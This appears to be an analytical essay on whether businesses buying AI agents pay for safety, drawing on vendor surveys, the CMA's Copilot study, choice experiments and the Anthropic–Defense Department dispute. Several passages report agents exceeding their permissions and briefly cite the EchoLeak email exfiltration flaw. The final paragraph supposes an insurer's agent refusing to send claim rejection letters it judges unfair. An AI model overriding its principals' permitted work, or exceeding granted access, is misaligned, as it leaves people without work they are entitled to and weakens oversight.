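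Buyers' stated preferences are what they say they want, while their revealed preferences are what they choose when they have to accept a tradeoff, such as a higher price or a missing feature. A security veto is a security team's refusal to accept a product that falls below the team's minimum standard. A company can talk a lot about safety and enforce a strict veto without ever paying extra for a safer agent.

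Suppose the insurer is choosing among three agents that do the same work, and its security team rejects any agent with more than five serious incidents per 100 customers a year:

| Agent | Serious incidents per 100 customers a year | Price per seat a month |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | $35 |
| Average | 4 | $30 |
| Careless | 6 | $25 |

The insurer's security team rejects the careless agent, and procurement then buys the average one because it is cheaper than the careful one. The insurer could truthfully tell a pollster that security decided the purchase, even though the careful vendor lost the sale to a rival with twice as many incidents. An insurer that would have paid $35 could give the same answer, so pollsters can't tell the two apart by asking whether security matters.

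Real buyers can't look up incident rates, so their security teams base the veto on things they can check, such as whether the agent keeps logs. A vendor can avoid the veto without making its agent behave any better.

### Six surveys

Most of the companies that survey buyers about agents also sell products to those buyers. CrewAI, whose survey Digital Commerce 360 reported, makes software for building and managing agents. Okta, which published *Survey* (2026), sells systems that control who can log in to what. Jitterbit, which published *AI Workers Are Clocking In*, makes software that connects business programs. Zenity, which commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), sells security for agents.

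The other two sponsors have less direct interests. *AI Adoption in Software Market* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey by Gartner Digital Markets, which runs software review sites and sells marketing to vendors. VentureBeat, a technology publication, presented the findings of *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* at its own conference.

| Sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
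| CrewAI | 500 senior executives at companies with at least 5,000 employees | Top factor in judging an agent platform | Security and governance 34%, integration 30%, reliability and performance 24%, speed and size of the return 2% |
| Okta | 150 IT and security decision-makers | Effect of agent controls on renewals | Significant requirement 17%, strong influence 59%, moderate influence 22% |
| Jitterbit | More than 1,500 business leaders | Criteria influencing the final purchase, up to three each | AI accountability 47.3%, speed of implementation 42.6%, vendor's reputation or existing relationship 37.7%, total cost 36.5%, ready-made integration 36% |
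| Gartner Digital Markets | 3,385 software buyers in 11 countries | Challenges in adopting AI | Using AI effectively 43%, security 38%, compatibility 37%, funding 22% |
| VentureBeat | 573 self-selected respondents in five surveys | How companies control their agents | 69% let at least some agents share credentials |
| Zenity, with the Cloud Security Alliance | Organisations (the summary gives no number) | Experience with agents | 53% had agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", 47% had a security incident involving an agent |

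Security does well wherever it appears in the first four rows, but less well than the sponsors' headlines imply. In CrewAI's survey it beat integration by about 20 people out of 500, a lead that could easily be chance. Jitterbit's headline is that 47% consider AI accountability "the most important factor", but respondents could tick up to three of five criteria and didn't rank them. They ticked about two each, so if they had chosen at random, about 40% would have ticked each criterion. Accountability was only seven percentage points above that.

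Okta emphasises that 98% of respondents will consider agent controls when they renew their software, but only 17%, or about 26 people, called the controls a significant requirement. With a sample this small, the true figure could be roughly 11% to 23%. The other 81% said the controls would influence them, which doesn't commit them to any particular decision.

### How sponsors, samples and wording affect the answers

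A survey's sponsor chooses the questions, so it can get answers useful to it without faking anything. Okta asked respondents about Cross App Access, a protocol it promotes for managing agents' connections to other programs, and 95% said it would make them more confident about deploying AI. Okta also reports that 76% saw the protocol as a critical or strong influence on what they buy and renew. That figure is the sum of the 17% and 59% it gives for agent controls in general, so it is hard to know which of the two respondents had in mind.

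The choice of respondents matters just as much. Okta surveyed IT and security staff, the people most likely to veto an agent, and heard little from departments like claims, which want the agent's work done. Every executive in CrewAI's survey planned to expand the use of agents, and none reported zero benefit from them. That may reflect a boom, but the survey seems to have missed companies that tried agents and gave up. VentureBeat's respondents volunteered for a survey about agents' reliability, so they may have had more trouble with agents than most.

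The wording also mixes safety with other things. "Security and governance" covers an agent's resistance to hidden instructions, but also paperwork for auditors. Jitterbit's report links accountability to security, guardrails and the ability to trace what an agent did. With a good log, the insurer could find out which agent overpaid a claim. That would make the agent more accountable, but wouldn't by itself stop it from overpaying more claims. "Reliability and performance" combines careful work with fast work. None of the answer options concerned harm to people outside the company.

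Gartner's question is less closely tied to purchasing, because a buyer can find security challenging without choosing a safer product. But Gartner doesn't sell agents or security tools, and its sample includes 1,676 small businesses, a group mostly missing from the other surveys. It found that more buyers worried about getting AI to work than about security. Gartner does have a commercial interest in another of its findings, that successful buyers rely on software review sites, because it owns some of these sites and advised vendors to build a presence on them.

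The biggest problem with these surveys is that nobody had to give up a feature or spend another $5 a seat to get more security. CrewAI found that only 2% put return on investment first, which shows how odd the results can be. Digital Commerce 360 suggests that executives take the return for granted and worry about whether they can deploy agents safely. That may be right, but the insurer would give the same answer if it set a minimum standard for security and then bought the cheapest agent that met it.

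### What the same surveys reveal about conduct

Questions about what companies have already done are more informative, though respondents may still not be entirely truthful. According to VentureBeat, companies knowingly deployed agents before they had the controls to manage them. Two thirds either let agents release software changes after automated tests with no human review, or were working towards that within a year. Only 5% fully trusted the tests. Half had released an agent that passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed.

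Some of this may be reasonable. In the same research, 71% of respondents said that a quarter or fewer of their "agents" could complete multi-step tasks on their own. A company that mostly runs chatbots whose answers a person reads has less need for strict controls. Companies may also judge that an occasional failure costs less than waiting.

Shared credentials are harder to defend, because they make it difficult to tell which agent did what or to shut out one agent without stopping the others. Of the 74 companies that allowed sharing, 47 (64%) had suffered an incident or near miss, compared with nine of the 22 (41%) that gave every agent its own identity. With so few companies in the second group, chance alone could produce a gap that large about one time in 17. The gap may also arise because companies that share credentials run more agents. Even so, giving each agent its own identity is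 a well-known precaution that most of the companies hadn't taken.

Respondents said they meant to do better, with between 57% and 68% planning to add or change vendors within a year, depending on the type of control. VentureBeat didn't ask whether they would turn to big platforms or specialists. Such plans are also a poor guide to behaviour, since few of the buyers in Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey had changed model vendor. Adding a vendor, however, is much easier than leaving one.

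Companies often use more than one agent platform. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 44% of organisations used two or three, 43% used four or more, and only 5% used one. A safer rival may therefore be able to sell to a company that already has Microsoft's agents. But several platforms are harder to supervise than one, and many of the organisations had no up-to-date list of their agents.

### When employees get round the veto

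A security veto protects a company only if employees obey it. According to Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, 71% of British employees had used consumer AI tools at work without approval, and 51% did so every week. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 54% of organisations had between one and 100 unauthorised agents. Microsoft and Zenity sell remedies for this problem, so they have reason to exaggerate it, but their figures agree with Microsoft's earlier warning about agents that employees install themselves.

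A strict veto can therefore cause more leaks than it prevents. Suppose an agent would leak four files a year at the insurer if approved, while unapproved tools would leak 12 if every employee used them. If the security team rejects the agent and 40% of employees turn to unapproved tools, the insurer can expect to leak 4.8 files a year instead of four. The security team may still prefer to reject the agent, because it would take the blame for a leak from a product it had approved.

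This makes it harder to infer from a veto that a company prefers safety. A manager may tell a pollster that security comes first while employees at the same company paste a customer's letter into a chatbot at home. The employees' behaviour also favours agents that come with a software suite, because they have less reason to look elsewhere when a tool is already on their screens.

### Why customers choose Copilot

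Interviews by an agency with nothing to sell deserve more weight than these surveys. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) appointed Jigsaw Research, as part of its investigation of Microsoft, to study how the company's British customers decide what to buy, what alternatives they have and whether they could switch (CMA, *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, 2026). Customers reportedly often chose Copilot because they perceived it as secure and it worked with the rest of Microsoft's software.

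Interviews let people give their own reasons instead of choosing from a sponsor's list, and the interviewer can ask what they mean. But qualitative research uses small samples and can't measure how common a reason is, so "often" can't be converted into a percentage. The interviews also covered Microsoft's customers, who may be defending a choice they made years ago.

A company that calls Copilot "secure" may have checked that Copilot keeps data in the company's own section of Microsoft's cloud, under a contract its lawyers have already approved. That is a real advantage, and a company that chooses Copilot for this reason is choosing on one aspect of safety. The company may instead mean that Copilot resists hidden instructions better than other agents do, which few customers could know. Or it may mean only that it has dealt with Microsoft for 20 years.

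To learn whether a customer chose Copilot for its resistance to attack or because it trusts Microsoft's name, an interviewer could ask what the customer had tested, whether it had compared Copilot with another agent, and what news would change its mind. A customer that chose it for its resistance to attack should have taken some interest in EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw that let an outsider extract confidential information by sending an email, while one that trusts the name would probably assume that Microsoft had dealt with it.

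It is reasonable to put some trust in a familiar name. Microsoft has more money to spend on testing than a start-up and more to lose from a disaster. Suppose the insurer thinks there is an 80% chance that Microsoft is careful but only a 50% chance that an unknown start-up is. Using the earlier incident rates of 2% for a careful vendor and 6% for a careless one, the insurer expects an incident rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8% from Microsoft and 4% from the start-up. If everything else is equal, it should choose Microsoft.

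The insurer gives the start-up the same 4% estimate even if the start-up is careful. To overtake Microsoft, the start-up has to convince the insurer that it is more than 80% likely to be careful, which would take more than 33 years without an incident. The insurer is judging safety as well as it can, but its choice rewards a well-known name and gives Microsoft little reason to make this agent safer.

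Customers who wrote to the CMA described a similar mixture of reasons. *Invitation to Comment*, an anonymous response from a company with a large international IT system, credits Microsoft with benefits in integration and security but also reports problems with flexibility and switching. Microsoft told the CMA to expect "considerable heterogeneity in customer behaviour", with many organisations using different providers for different products. Both accounts could be right, since a company may shop around for a database but never consider replacing its email.

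In the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 82% of users said they wouldn't want to go back to working without Copilot. Concerns about security and sensitive data reduced the benefits in a minority of cases. The 82% figure compares having Copilot with not having it, so it doesn't show whether civil servants would have preferred a safer agent from another company.

### Putting a price on security

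Economists have a better method than asking people whether something matters. In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and other features. The researcher then estimates how much each feature affects the choices. In a simple version, the appeal of an agent is

a × capability − b × incident rate − c × price

where a, b and c show how much buyers care about each. The amount they would pay to cut the incident rate by one percentage point is b/c. If b is 6 and c is 2, for example, a one-point cut is worth $3 a seat.

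Consumers in such experiments are willing to pay for security. In *Are Home Internet Users Willing to Pay ISPs for Improvements in Cyber Security?* (2013), Brent Rowe and Dallas Wood asked American home internet users to choose between packages, and estimated that they would pay up to $7.24 a month for better protection. Users cared more about protection from identity theft than about stopping their computers from harming other people. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (2020), Shane Johnson and colleagues tested security labels on household devices. People were more likely to choose a device with a label, and would pay about as much for security as for extra functions.

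Those choices were hypothetical, and people can be much less careful when real money is at stake. In *It's All About the Benjamins* (2011), Nicolas Christin and colleagues offered internet users a small payment to download and run an unknown program. The program was harmless, but the users had no way of knowing that. When the payment was one cent, 22% of the people who saw the offer ran the program, and when it was a dollar, 43% did.

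Corporate buyers differ from both groups because they have specialists and spend someone else's money. An experiment on agents would need to give the insurer's security, claims and procurement staff the same choices, first separately and then as a committee. It should also test whether buyers would pay for safety above the minimum. If the committee would pay $5 a seat to cut incidents from 6% to 4% but nothing to cut them from 4% to 2%, it rejects agents below a minimum level of safety but doesn't value improvements beyond it. Some choices should include an $18 discount for taking the suite's agent, to see how many buyers still choose the safer one.

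Ordinary purchases are a poor substitute for such an experiment because products rarely differ only in safety. Companies that bought Microsoft's E5 licence got logs and security tools along with telephone and analysis features, so we can't tell from the price what they would have paid for the logs alone. Public bodies may also change suites for reasons other than safety. The few London boroughs that have moved to Google's suite did so largely to save money.

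### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the chief information security officer of the bank JPMorganChase, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. He wrote that the way vendors now deliver software over the internet was "quietly enabling cyber attackers". He said that competition had led vendors to put new features ahead of security, and that companies had come to depend on a small number of providers. He added that over the previous three years the bank repeatedly had to cut off suppliers that attackers had broken into.

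One of Opet's examples was close to an AI agent. It was an AI service that organises calendars and connects directly to a company's email. The service could save a lot of time, but an attacker who took it over would gain access to confidential messages. Four months later, attackers stole Drift's credentials in much the way he had described.

The letter asked vendors to put security ahead of new products, turn on protections by default, and replace annual certificates with continuous evidence that their controls worked. It urged other customers to reject unsafe ways of connecting software. The letter is stronger evidence than a survey answer, because a bank that publicly complains about its suppliers risks annoying them and drawing attention to its own weaknesses. But it named no vendor, set no deadline and didn't offer to pay more for safer products, so it is still a stated preference.

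It is also puzzling that JPMorgan needed to write the letter. The bank planned to spend about $18 billion on technology in 2025, and if any company could get better security by asking for it, JPMorgan could. The letter may mean that even JPMorgan lacked the power to change how large vendors built their products. The bank may also have been getting private concessions already and wanted other buyers to ask for the same things, which would make it easier for vendors to agree because they could spread the cost of redesigning a connection across many customers.

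### Market shares and safety reputations

If buyers rewarded safety, developers with better reputations for it should win more business. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded AI developers on their safety practices, and in the same month Menlo Ventures estimated their shares of enterprise use:

| Developer | Safety grade | Share of enterprise use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 32% |
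| OpenAI | C | 25% |
| Google | C− | 20% |
| Meta | D | 9% |

The order is the same in both columns, but four companies are too few to prove much, and Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic. The timing is a bigger problem for the idea that safety explains the shares. Anthropic already had a reputation for caution in late 2023, when its share was far below OpenAI's. That reputation has hardly changed since, so it can't by itself explain why Anthropic's share almost tripled. Anthropic's models did change, and they became especially popular with programmers.

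Safety could still have contributed. Companies may have wanted a cautious supplier but bought from Anthropic only once its models were good enough, in which case caution and performance were both necessary. A developer that can control its models well may also make more dependable products, so buyers who care only about quality would favour it. But buyers in Menlo's survey who switched did so for performance, and the lead in VentureBeat's 2026 surveys changed faster than a supplier's reputation could have changed.

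The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a better test because it damaged OpenAI's reputation suddenly. In August, VentureBeat's respondents named OpenAI's platform as their main one more often than any other, though the sample had changed since July. *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* (Cawley, 2026) reported in October that British small businesses' spending on AI tools had reached a new high, with OpenAI not far behind Anthropic. Neither finding is consistent with a collapse in OpenAI's business sales.

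A smaller penalty could be hard to see. If OpenAI's sales would have grown by 30% without the break-in and grew by 20% with it, they would still look healthy. Many customers were already under contract, and large companies that signed in August had probably been negotiating since spring. Buyers may also have thought the experimental agents were different from the product on sale. A better test would compare OpenAI's new contracts in banking and health care, where a security team's objections carry more weight, with those in less regulated industries, and would account for new models released by OpenAI and its rivals.

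### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US Department of Defense punished Anthropic over a safety restriction. The previous July, the department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It announced xAI's contract about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had posted antisemitic messages, so a recent safety failure evidently didn't disqualify a vendor. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

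The department said it had no plans for either use and that the law already restricted them. In its view, elected governments and military commanders should decide how to use a tool they have lawfully bought, and a supplier that could object in the middle of an operation would endanger soldiers. Anthropic replied that the law didn't yet account for AI's ability to assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from data the government may legally buy. It also argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own.

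Anthropic's second argument concerns safety in the ordinary sense, because an unreliable weapon may kill the wrong people. The restriction on surveillance instead protects outsiders from an agent that does exactly what its user wants. A buyer has little reason to pay for that protection and may well pay to avoid it.

Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military. Hegseth said that military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, although the formal notice in March was narrower. Within hours of the announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement also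 ruled out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department may therefore have objected less to the limits than to a supplier claiming the right to make the final decision about them.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. On 8 April, however, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, which kept Anthropic out of defence contracts.

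The contract mattered little to Anthropic. Its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February, so the full $200 million would have been about 1.4% of annual revenue even if the department had spent it all in one year. The risk of losing other customers was more serious. Anthropic's executives told the court that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Some customers had paused negotiations or asked for a right to cancel. Anthropic had every reason to stress the harm because it was asking the court for protection, but those customers were also behaving sensibly, since a manufacturer that sells to the military couldn't risk its defence contracts for a better agent.

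Anthropic's sales still kept growing. In April it reported annualised revenue of more than $30 billion, and the number of customers spending over $1 million a year had risen from more than 500 in February to more than 1,000. Demand for its coding tools could explain most of this growth, and Lin's ruling may have reassured some customers. Anthropic's consumer app reached the top of Apple's American download chart just after the dispute became public, which suggests that some people were rewarding the company for its stand, although downloading a free app is much easier than moving a company's agents.

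The dispute is an imperfect guide to how businesses treat restrictions, since few buyers could tell a vendor's other customers to stay away. But an ordinary company can quietly penalise a vendor for a restriction. If the insurer's agent refused to send rejection letters that it judged unfair, the claims department could replace it at the next renewal with one that would send them. The insurer would not have to explain why, and the claimants would never know that a different agent had handled their claims.
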